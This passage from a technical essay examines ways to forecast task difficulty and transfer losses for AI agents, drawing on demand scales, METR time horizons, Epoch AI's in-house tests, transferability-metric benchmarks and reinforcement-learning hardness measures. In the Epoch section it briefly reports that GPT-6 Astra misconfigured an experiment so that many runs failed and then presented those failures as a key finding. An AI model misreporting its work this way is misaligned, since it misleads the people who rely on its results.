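4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, this percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability would stay the same because the success rate at each level would not change. An ability should therefore carry over to a test with a different mix of questions. The fit involves one strong assumption. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and give it half of the total weight, so abilities above 5 depend partly on that choice.

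Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demand profile gives a rough forecast. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 19 ratings and the model's past results. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect forecasts score 1.

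The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the predictor's training, and 0.75 for benchmarks left out entirely. A fine-tuned language model that took the questions themselves as input did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It also needed 300 hours of computation for each model, while the predictor based on ratings needed four seconds.

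A score of 0.75 is useful for a forecast that uses none of the model's answers from the new benchmark. The forecast probabilities were off by only about 4 points on average, although larger errors on individual benchmarks can cancel out in such an average. Forecasts for reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to gaps in the range of demands and a shortage of very hard questions. They expect a broader set to restore most of the accuracy, which is plausible but untested. The shortage matters more for today's models, since OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, already answered 84% of the questions correctly.

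The scales are a kind of description, and GPT-4o would give the notes in hospitals A and B the same ratings, so the impossibility argument applies here too. The forecasts work on new benchmarks as long as a task with a demand of 4 is about as hard there as on the old ones. This seems roughly true for exam-style questions with standard answers.

### Human time and messiness

One of the 18 scales is based on the logarithm of the time that a competent person needs for the task. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own, uses human time as its main measure of difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers had skilled people do tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The curve behind it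 has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is an hour and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. This was becoming too short for the best agents, so METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. METR's web page of the latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses this version.

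The horizon varies widely between domains. When METR applied the method to other domains, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because agents perceive screens poorly. If the agent in the example had a horizon of 1.5 minutes for such tasks instead of an hour, its success rate on 15-minute tasks would be 9% instead of 80%. The time a task takes a human is therefore not enough to predict how well an agent will do when it moves from one kind of work to another.

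Part of the gap between test tasks and real work may come from what METR calls *messiness*. METR scored tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the task is novel, involves limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Agents did much worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on both. None of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Forecasts for that kind of work must therefore extend the pattern beyond the observed range.

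A broader objection is that the effort a task takes people need not predict how hard it is for a machine. People multiply large numbers slowly and recognise faces instantly, and for decades the reverse was true of computers. Current models are still uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's newest model close to general human-level ability at computer work, but still finds important parts of many tasks where AI is much worse than people. Mollick adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors. This also makes them harder to forecast from a description.

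Supporters of human time can reply that it only needs to rank tasks correctly within one domain, where the tasks require similar skills. A separate horizon for each domain would then account for the differences between domains. That works, but it requires a test in every new domain, so using human time no longer avoids sampling the target tasks. The demand scales instead rate each skill separately. They would rate multiplication high on quantitative reasoning and low on everything else, and each model's results would show whether that makes multiplication hard for that model.

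Length can also mislead within a domain. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test item with ten simple additions, all of which must be right, is harder than an item with one, even though each sum is equally easy. An agent that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time. A way of checking its own answers might help this agent more than better mathematical ability would.

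### Information that a model can use

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures difficulty for a chosen family of models, called V, rather than by human effort. It treats information as useful only to a reader who can extract it. Encrypting a text, for example, makes it useless to most readers, even though someone with the key can still recover all the information. *V-usable information* measures how much the inputs help models in V predict the correct answers. The less of it a dataset contains, the harder the dataset is for V.

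To estimate it, researchers train one model on the inputs and correct answers, and train another on the same answers with blank inputs. The score for a single example is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g(y | x) − log₂ g₀(y)

PVI is *pointwise V-information*, x is the input, and y is the correct answer. g(y | x) is the probability that the model with inputs assigns to y, and g₀(y) is the probability that the model without inputs assigns to it. The average PVI over examples that neither model trained on estimates V-usable information.

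If two answers are equally common, the model without inputs gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model with inputs gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the score is about 0.85 bits and the example is easy. If it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.2, the score is −1.32 bits, because the input lowered the probability of the correct answer.

The paper finds more usable information for BERT, an early language model, in the SNLI dataset than in MultiNLI. Both datasets contain pairs of sentences where one may or may not follow from the other, but MultiNLI is more varied. On datasets with a lot of usable information, scores for single examples correlate at 0.75 or more between different models and agree with people's judgments of difficulty. Much of the difficulty in those datasets therefore seems to come from the examples themselves, even though the measure is relative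 to a family of models.

V-usable information measures how well a model can do after training in the target, so it is relevant to the part of the transfer loss that even a local agent has. This information is the same for hospitals A and B, because a model that trains on B's codes learns them. A developer who wants to know how well an existing system will do in the target has to keep the system fixed and look at the probabilities it already gives to the target's correct answers.

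High usable information also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will transfer. In a popular hate speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words contain most of the information that BERT can use. A detector could score well on that dataset by learning those words, then miss subtler abuse or different slang on another website.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on a sample of its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group's researchers gave the models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The researchers graded the output against the rubrics they would apply to an employee, where 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task. The October test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The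 top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 166. Anyone at Epoch who had used the index to choose between the two would have expected a difference that didn't appear in the work.

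Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two in the title. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index. Epoch therefore can't tell from a model's leading position on the index whether it can hand over its work to that model.

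Still, the sample is small. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), the margin of error on the average gap across 11 tasks would be about 17 points, so two models with equal scores could still differ in ability. The sample also isn't quite random. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are harder than Epoch's work as a whole.

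A model's rank can also depend on the kind of work in the sample. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. A software company that relied on the overall ranking could therefore pick the wrong model. It might learn more by testing models on a dozen of its own tasks than from results on 206 tasks that come mostly from other fields.

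The standard for success matters as much as the choice of tasks. Hong and colleagues stress that an output with a score of 65% is a failed task, because a manager would reject it or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The output may have met many items of the rubric, but its main conclusion was wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a stricter measure, counting a freelance project as a success only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best model, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects. A developer can't tell which kind of work is harder by comparing a score of 65% in one report with a success rate of 15.8% in another.

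### Targets that no one can sample yet

The clearest advantage of a complexity measure is that it might work before anyone has access to the target domain. A company that wants to send a vehicle under an ice shelf may have no tasks from there to test it on, and a regulator can't let a car onto city streets just to find out whether it is safe there.

In many cases, though, the tasks exist before anyone introduces the system. Epoch's staff were already doing the work that Epoch gave to the models, and a hospital has years of old notes with known outcomes. Developers can test a system on such records, or run it alongside people without acting on its answers. If they have inputs but no correct answers, they can pay experts to label a few hundred, which also lets them check the assumption behind methods such as Average Thresholded Confidence. Choosing test tasks carefully can reduce the cost.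 *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the demand scales to choose a small subset of a benchmark that can stand in for the whole.

Old records have limits too. They show what people asked other people to do, and users may bring different requests to an AI system once they learn what it is good at. For robots and vehicles, a record can't show what would have happened after a different action. The underwater vehicle's six successful trials in Chesapeake Bay sampled only calm water, and no statistical formula can predict from them how it would perform in a storm. For a target like that, developers may have only a description, and it would be a mistake to discard it just because it relies on assumptions.

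### Rare failures

A small sample is especially likely to miss rare but serious failures. If a system passes n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For small samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 39% for six trials. Even if the trials in the bay had been a random sample of the vehicle's future missions, they couldn't have ruled out a failure rate of more than a third. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

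The usual reply is to test dangerous situations more often than they occur. Suppose one car journey in a thousand involves a child running into the road. If a car handles 300 simulated cases without a failure, its failure rate in such cases is probably below 1%, so these failures should affect fewer than one journey in 100,000. Establishing that from random journeys would have taken about 300,000 of them. The method requires a simulator that resembles the street closely enough, and someone who has thought of children running into the road and knows how often it happens. Doctor and colleagues' term "environment space" means something close to a list of the situations that can occur in a domain, with their frequencies.

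## How to test a measure against transfer failures

A developer who uses domain complexity to predict transfer difficulty assumes that agents will lose more performance in target domains with higher complexity scores. This assumption may be false, and a table of results from trained agents could disprove it.

### A test that a measure could fail

With ten domains, the test could go like this:

1. Write down the formula and all its settings, including how finely to divide each variable and whether a higher value means more complexity or less. State which result would count as a failure.
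2. Choose ten domains whose complexity and distance from each other vary independently.
3. Train several kinds of agent in each domain, with several runs of each kind.
4. Test every agent in all ten domains.
5. Forecast the losses in one target using only results from the other nine, compare the forecast with what happened, and repeat this for each target.

The settings in the first step can change the test's result. In CartPole, entropy falls under heavy gravity, and agents do worse. A researcher who decided only after seeing this that lower entropy means more complexity could count it as a success for the measure.

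The second step is to separate complexity from distance. If all the complex targets are also far from the sources, nobody can tell which property caused the losses. The test needs some pairs like the boat with swapped controls, where the target is distant but no more complex, and others like two neighbouring harbours, where the target is close but has much more traffic. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, which tested language models on the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They chose the languages so that no single feature, such as the amount of available text or the script, always went together with another. Even so, a language's grammatical distance from English had a correlation of 0.8 with the number of pieces the models split its words into.

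The test needs several kinds of agent because a measure might work for neural networks but fail for planning software. Testing every agent in all ten domains also gives each agent's home score and the score of a local agent in each target domain. Researchers can then check whether complexity predicts the local agents' losses and distance predicts the rest of the loss.

### Ninety pairs but only ten targets

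Ten domains give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of source and target. A common way to test a forecasting rule is to set aside a random 30% of the results, here 27 pairs, and fit the rule to the other 63. But each target occurs in nine pairs, so for a typical test pair, five or six of the other eight results for the same target are among the 63 used to fit the rule. A rule that ignored complexity and just stored each target's average loss could therefore score well, although it would be useless for an eleventh domain.

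The effect can be large. Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyLM*, forecast how well two translation systems, NLLB and M2M100, would translate between eight Indonesian regional languages. The forecasts used features such as the amount of training text and the distance between the languages. These are the typical errors for two forecasting methods, on a 100-point scale of translation quality:

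| Method | System | Random split | Whole language held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NLLB | 1.11 | 8.28 |
| Decision trees | M2M100 | 2.45 | 7.83 |
| Polynomial | NLLB | 4.68 | 7.90 |
| Polynomial | M2M100 | 4.70 | 7.07 |

In the random split, the decision trees look two to four times as accurate as the polynomial. For a new language, they are slightly less accurate, so a researcher who relied on the random split would pick the wrong method.

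Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, found the same problem in predictions of which drugs act on which proteins. Simple rules that used only information about the protein did about as well as advanced models. When the researchers balanced the test so that each drug and each protein had about as many positive as negative cases, the performance of these rules fell almost to chance.

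The remedy is the held-out target test, which Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) applied to collections of heart ultrasound images in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*. A stricter version also removes the results of agents that trained in the held-out domain, since these contain information about it too. With ten domains, that leaves 72 of the 90 pairs. Near-duplicate domains need to be held out together. If two of the ten are CartPole with gravity at 9.8 and at 10, holding out only one hides almost nothing. Ahmadian and colleagues object that full separation can remove too much data, especially when each result involves three or more items. That is a real drawback, but a developer facing an unfamiliar target needs to know how well the forecast works on such targets.

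### Perfect rankings by chance

The number of targets also limits what the test can prove. With 90 independent results, a correlation of 0.21 would pass the usual 5% significance test. But a measure of target complexity takes only ten different values, and with ten independent results the correlation has to reach 0.63.

With four domains, even a perfect result means little. Four domains can be put in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a measure that has nothing to do with difficulty has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly. Studies this small do exist, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* compared four training environments. If researchers try five unrelated measures on four domains, the chance that at least one of them gives a perfect ranking is

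1 − (23/24)⁵ ≈ 19%

If researchers don't fix the direction in advance and would also accept the exact reverse order, each measure has a 1 in 12 chance of ranking the four domains perfectly by luck. Training more agents in the same domains makes each loss estimate more precise but doesn't change that chance. With two more domains and the direction fixed in advance, the chance would fall to 1 in 720.

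### What a measure has to beat

A complexity measure is worth calculating only if it improves on simpler forecasts. The simplest uses only the agent's score in the source domain and assumes that high scorers there will also do well elsewhere. Another uses only the distance between the domains. If adding complexity to these two doesn't reduce the forecast error on held-out target domains, a developer can leave it out.

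The hardest baseline to beat is a few trial runs in the target domain. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, 25 random trials give a success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A complexity forecast that is typically off by 10 points is therefore about as accurate as running 25 trials. Such a forecast saves a lot of work when each trial requires sending a vehicle under an ice shelf, but very little when a trial is a question to a chatbot.

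Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14 languages and used it to forecast scores in a 15th. Its features included the size of the language model, the amount of web text in each language and the language's distance from English. The error was 5.98 percentage points, 39% less than with a simple average. Adding trial results from ten problem templates in the new language reduced the error to 4.19 points. Some of the remaining error is noise in the scores themselves, which have a standard error of about 2.3 points even with all 100 templates.

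The trial can use agents other than the one in question. When Anugraha and colleagues added results from smaller translation models, and from the two systems before their final training, the error for a held-out language fell below 4 points.

### How much the winner depends on the test

A measure that passes a test with one set of domains may not pass with another. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) studied this for five transferability metrics. Each experiment combined a pool of pretrained networks, a target, and a way of scoring the metrics, such as a rank correlation. For segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, they trained networks on 17 image collections, then trained each one further on the other 16. For every target, they formed all possible pools of 11 of the 16 networks. Including a similar study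 of image classification, they ran about 715,000 experiments.

They then compared experiments that differed in only one component. An agreement of 1 means that both experiments ranked the five metrics in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated:

| What changed | Agreement, segmentation | Agreement, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Way of scoring | 0.53 | 0.69 |
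| Pool of networks | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The result in the last row probably looks better than it should, because any two pools of 11 out of 16 networks share at least six. The target mattered most in both studies. The best metric overall also differed. LogME, which estimates how well a network's existing features account for the target's labels, was best in 56% of the segmentation experiments but only 17% of the classification ones. NLEEP, which groups the target's images by those features and compares the groups with the labels, was best in 4% of the segmentation experiments and 73% of the classification ones.

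In another experiment from the same study, the researchers made 100 target tasks from each of four image collections by keeping between 2% and 100% of the classes. Counting the classes ranked the tasks almost as well as the best metric did (0.866 against 0.898). When every task kept half of the classes, the count was the same for all of them and couldn't rank them, while the best metric fell to 0.543. A crude complexity measure can therefore score well just because the test varied what the measure counts.

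Later studies found more instability. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) reports that the average correlation for one leading metric was 0.562 when the networks had trained on ImageNet and 0.143 when they had trained on CIFAR-100. Sorkhei and colleagues found that LogME was among the best predictors of the final score when only the domain changed, but among the worst when the task changed too.

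Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, showed that doing well on a standard test barely requires looking at the target. They ranked the test's 11 networks in one fixed order, mostly from large to small, and used it for every target. This ranking scored 0.91 on average, against 0.57 for the best metric. They seem to have chosen the order after looking at the results, so 0.91 is somewhat generous, but the metrics had the advantage of using the target's data. Any test of a complexity measure should include a fixed forecast like this one.

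The results used to test a measure can also be unstable. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) compared 12 sources for a breast ultrasound task. A network pretrained on colon tissue ranked second by accuracy but eleventh by a score less sensitive to unequal class sizes. LogME's forecasts also varied across five random samples of about 27 ultrasound images each, ranking a network pretrained on blood cells as the best source four times and the worst once.

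### Good correlations and missed failures

Even a stable, accurate forecast of the average loss may be no help against dangerous failures. In this invented example, a company forecasts how many points its underwater vehicle will lose at eight sites, on a 100-point scale, and then sends it on 1,000 missions at each:

| Site | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm bay | 2 | 3 | 0 |
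| Lake | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Fish farm | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| River mouth | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Open coast | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| Harbour | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| Reef | 24 | 21 | 0 |
| Kelp forest | 30 | 31 | 2 |

The forecast correlates very strongly with actual loss (0.98), but weakly and negatively with the number of vehicles lost (−0.18). A regulator that approved every site with a forecast below 10 points would approve the fish farm, where nets caused three quarters of all vehicle losses, and reject the reef, where the vehicle was slow but safe.

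Better forecasts of the average wouldn't solve this, because losing 12 vehicles in 1,000 missions lowers the average score by at most 1.2 points, even if each of those missions scores zero. A test for dangerous failures needs a definition of them set in advance, a separate forecast of how often they will happen, and separate counts of misses and false alarms. If two of ten targets are dangerous, flagging two at random has a 1 in 45 chance of catching both, so catching both with two flags would be fairly good evidence. False alarms matter because flagging all ten would also catch both.

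The forecasts by Enevoldsen and colleagues show a similar gap in real data. They correlated at 0.96 with the actual scores, yet one model, Apertus-70B, scored 23% in English against a forecast of 75%. The language features explained 92% of the differences in difficulty between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. A purely intrinsic measure can't predict that second kind of variation at all.

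### Ceilings, narrow ranges and scarce data

Some tests can't give a useful answer because the results hardly differ. In the study by Claßen and colleagues, all 12 sources scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on a blood-cell task, so their ranking there depended on differences in the third decimal place. In CartPole, performance clearly falls only when gravity is above 180 m/s², so a test that stopped at 150 m/s² would have almost no losses to predict. Singh and colleagues recommend leaving out targets where every score is above 99%. Targets where every agent fails completely are just as uninformative.

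The correlation also depends on how widely the domains vary in complexity. Suppose complexity has a correlation of 0.8 with loss, and the relationship is linear with the same scatter everywhere. The expected correlation is about 0.55 in a set of domains with half the spread in complexity, and about 0.94 in a set with twice the spread. Researchers can therefore make the same measure look mediocre or excellent by choosing domains with similar or very different complexity.

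A narrow range of scores has the opposite effect on forecast errors, making the forecast look better. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports smaller errors when the test texts came from a different field than the training texts, which seems to be the harder case. But the scores there ranged only from 0.2 to 19.9, compared with 6.5 to 49.5 for texts from the same field. When all the scores are low, any forecast of a low score will have a fairly small error. Researchers should therefore also report the error they would get by always forecasting the average score.

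A measure of complexity can also predict poor performance because the more complex domains have less training data. Language models do worse in languages such as Turkish, which build long words out of many parts, than in languages such as English. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) tests several explanations and finds that the gap shrinks most when the training sets are the same size, after correcting for the fact that some languages need more bytes to express the same content. The paper concludes that the differences come from the amount of data and that complex word structure makes no language harder to learn. A later review, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), concludes that complexity still predicts performance, but much more weakly once researchers control for the amount of data or for how the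 models split up words.

A complexity measure that only stands in for a lack of data can still give good forecasts as long as complex domains remain short of data. It will fail in a city where a company has recorded millions of hours of driving, or in a simple mine where no one has recorded any. If researchers train the agents themselves, they can give each domain the same amount of data and see whether complexity still predicts the losses. They usually can't do this for pretrained models, so they need to include the amount of data as another baseline. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimated the amount of data from the number of web pages in each language, and it affected the scores about three times as much as distance from English did.

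## Can difficulty be computed before an agent is trained?

Researchers can first test whether a measure predicts how hard a single environment is for an agent trained there from the start, which is easier than predicting transfer. A measure that fails this test is unlikely to predict the part of the transfer loss that even a local agent incurs.

Most of the tests come from *reinforcement learning* (RL), where an agent tries actions in an environment and receives rewards for some of the results. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy to earn a higher total reward.

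### Guessing a policy

One way to judge an environment's difficulty is to measure how often an untrained agent solves it by luck. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, did this for five classic control tasks. They gave small neural networks random weights and ran each network for 20 episodes without learning. For each task, they tested three network designs, with 10,000 networks per design.

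In CartPole, more than 3% of the simplest networks scored above 195 out of 200, the usual threshold for success. If a share p of networks succeeds, finding one takes 1/p guesses on average, or about 33 here. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial, which is a problem for research on domain complexity because so much of its evidence comes from CartPole. In MountainCar, most networks got the lowest possible score, and none of the 30,000 reached the task's success threshold.

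A random network is a better measure of difficulty than a random sequence of actions, because it responds to the same situation in the same way every time. Oller and colleagues left open whether their results predict how well learning algorithms do, but a later comparison suggests that they don't predict it well. Across 12 tasks, random networks' average scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with trained agents' average scores.

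### How much the policy controls the score

That comparison comes from Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, who also sample random networks but ask a different question. Their measure, *policy information capacity* (PIC), is the amount of information that the choice of policy gives about the total reward:

PIC = H(R) − average of H(R | θ)

R is the total reward, θ is a set of network weights, and H is entropy. Suppose there are only two policies. In one game, the first policy always wins and the second always loses. In another game, both win half the time by chance. Wins and losses are equally common in both games, so H(R) is 1 bit in each. Knowing the policy removes all of this uncertainty in the first game, where PIC is 1 bit, and none of it in the second, where PIC is 0. An agent can learn from its results only in the first game.

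A variant called *policy-optimal information capacity* (POIC) replaces the total reward with a yes-no variable, "optimal or not". The probability of "optimal" in an episode with reward r is

exp((r − r_max) / η)

where r_max is the highest possible reward and η sets how strict the standard is. POIC therefore gives more weight to differences between good results than to differences between bad ones.

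Furuta and colleagues tested the measures on 12 tasks, from CartPole to a simulated humanoid, by comparing each measure with the average score of a range of learning algorithms. The correlation with these scores was 0.81 for POIC, 0.37 for the variance of the rewards and −0.35 for their entropy. PIC did less well than POIC. With only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.43 to 0.94, so POIC is probably useful, but how useful is unclear.

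Furuta and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that the measure depends on which policies they sample. The measure describes the environment as it appears to an untrained network. If the hard part comes late, such as a jump that an agent will attempt only once it can walk, random networks reveal little about it.

### Distances and gaps

If an environment is small enough for researchers to list every state, they can calculate its difficulty from the list without sampling any policies. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a software package called Colosseum for this purpose. They separate the difficulty of reaching all the states from the difficulty of working out the best action in each.

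The *diameter* measures the first. It is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another under the best policy for that trip, for the pair of states where this average is largest. In a row of ten rooms, the diameter is 9, or 18 if half of the agent's moves fail.

*Value gaps* are meant to measure the second. The gap for an action is how much total reward the agent gives up by taking it once and then playing perfectly:

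Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest it can expect after taking action a there. The gap Δ is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), and the hardness is the sum of 1/Δ over all the inferior actions. A gap of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum, and a gap of 0.01 adds 100. Smaller gaps add more because they are harder to detect. But choosing an action with a small gap reduces the total reward only slightly, so if all the gaps are tiny, the hardness is very large even though every policy is nearly optimal.

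A third measure, the *value norm*, is how much chance alone can change the agent's prospects from one step to the next.

Conserva and Rauber altered a simple grid world and compared the three measures with the reward that a well-tuned agent lost while learning. When they made moves fail more often, the agent lost more reward, the diameter rose much faster than the loss, and the value norm fell. When they enlarged the grid, the diameter rose more slowly than the loss. None of the three measures followed the loss in every test, though they compared trends and didn't calculate a correlation.

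In their larger benchmark of 80 environments, difficulty also depended on the algorithm. In several grid worlds made of connected rooms, Q-learning lost about 1% of the reward at stake, while posterior sampling lost all of it, partly because it ran out of computing time, so no single difficulty score for these environments could be right for both algorithms.

### The effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) lists every state of 155 environments, made from short versions of Atari games, other video games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would have the best average result if all later moves were random. PPO, a popular learning algorithm that changes its policy in small steps, found the best policy in 77% of these environments and in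 only 29% of the other 51.

Some environments require the agent to look further ahead before it can leave the rest to random play. The *effective horizon* measures how far, using this procedure:

1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, finish the episode with random moves. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, and repeat from the next state.

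If A is the number of actions available, the effective horizon is

H = min over k of (k + log_A m)

where m is the smallest number of random finishes with which the procedure finds the best policy at least half of the time.

For example, suppose a robot has to pass three pairs of doors. The right-hand door is always correct, and the left-hand door ends the game. The robot gets one point if it passes all three pairs and nothing otherwise. With k = 1, the robot tries each door once and then moves at random. A random finish after the first correct door earns the point a quarter of the time. Three finishes give a 58% chance of seeing the point at least once, and an 87.5% chance at the second pair, so the robot gets through with a probability of 51%. Two finishes would give only 33%. (A tie counts as a failure here.) The other values of k work in the same way:

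| Moves tried in full (k) | Random finishes needed (m) | k + log₂ m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The effective horizon is the smallest value, 2. If the robot instead gets a point for every correct door, trying each door once is enough to tell them apart, so the effective horizon is 1.

The difference is small with three pairs of doors but huge with 20. The procedure takes T² × A^H steps, where T is the length of an episode. With a single point at the end, H is 19 and the procedure takes about 210 million steps. With a point for every door, H is still 1 and it takes 800. Both versions have the same states, moves and best policy, so a measure that ignores rewards can't distinguish them.

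Laidlaw and colleagues then trained agents with PPO and with a deep Q-network (DQN) in all 155 environments. For the environments that each algorithm solved, they compared the number of steps it needed with several forecasts:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Number of steps ahead whose rewards matter, ignoring later ones | 0.69 | 0.58 |
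| Time that random play needs to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Steps needed by the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon did about as well as training an agent with the other algorithm. Forecasts based on the number of states and the number of action sequences, which resemble state-space and game-tree complexity, did badly. This result is the most direct evidence against measuring difficulty by size, because it covers far more environments than the comparison with solved board games.

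The effective horizon also correctly predicted, in 86% of cases, whether PPO would find the best policy within five million steps. Always predicting success would have been right in 61%. The 86% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off that best fit these results.

Forecasting the effect of a change was harder. Across 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards added as hints, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the forecast in the second row of the table, the correlation was lower for PPO (0.20) but higher for DQN (0.70).

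### Chance, images and a less favourable test

The original definition applies only to environments where the same action always has the same result. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended it to games with chance by replacing the number of random finishes with a value gap:

H = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ²))

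Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best, after looking k steps ahead. More than half of the 155 environments were still nearly solvable by looking one step ahead and assuming random play after that, even when each move had a 25% chance of repeating the previous one.

They also built a learning algorithm, SQIRL, on this idea. The number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. These correlations support their explanation of why learning works in some environments and not in others. SQIRL's step count isn't a forecast made before training, though, because SQIRL itself has to train, and the researchers tuned it separately for each environment.

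A later test was much less favourable. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) combined the diameter, the value gaps and the effective horizon in one linear formula for the reward that DQN lost while learning. Even with terms for the game family and the type of input, the formula explained only 9% of the variation in lost reward across four families of games.

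DQN's performance depended heavily on the type of input. It did worse with images than with a list of numbers in simple grid worlds, but better with images in versions of the Atari games Breakout and Freeway. Each game was the same with either input, so a measure calculated from its states and rules can't predict these differences. Separate formulas explained 60% of the variation for lists of numbers and 30% for images. Formulas for single families explained between 42% and 96%, but these percentages measure fit to known results, and a formula with more adjustable terms always fits better.

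The 9% is consistent with the earlier correlation of 0.81. The correlation is for ranking environments that PPO eventually solved, while the 9% comes from a linear fit to losses that include failures. Still, the 9% suggests that the effective horizon can't be relied on to compare very different environments, which a complexity measure for domains would have to do.

### Language-model agents

Random play is a poor measure of difficulty for an agent built on a language model. Random typing almost never produces a working program, so nearly every programming task would look impossible. The obvious alternative is to use the pretrained model's existing behavior as the baseline.

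The effective horizon can account for what an agent already tends to do, because the procedure can finish each episode with any policy. If the robot with the three pairs of doors already tends to go right, the effective horizon (with one point at the end) falls from 2 to 1. If it always goes left, the effective horizon rises to 3, because the robot has to try every sequence in full. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated these values for 82 environments, using policies trained on human play or in similar environments, and report that the values predicted how much PPO's training time changed. The policies were small game-playing networks, not language models.

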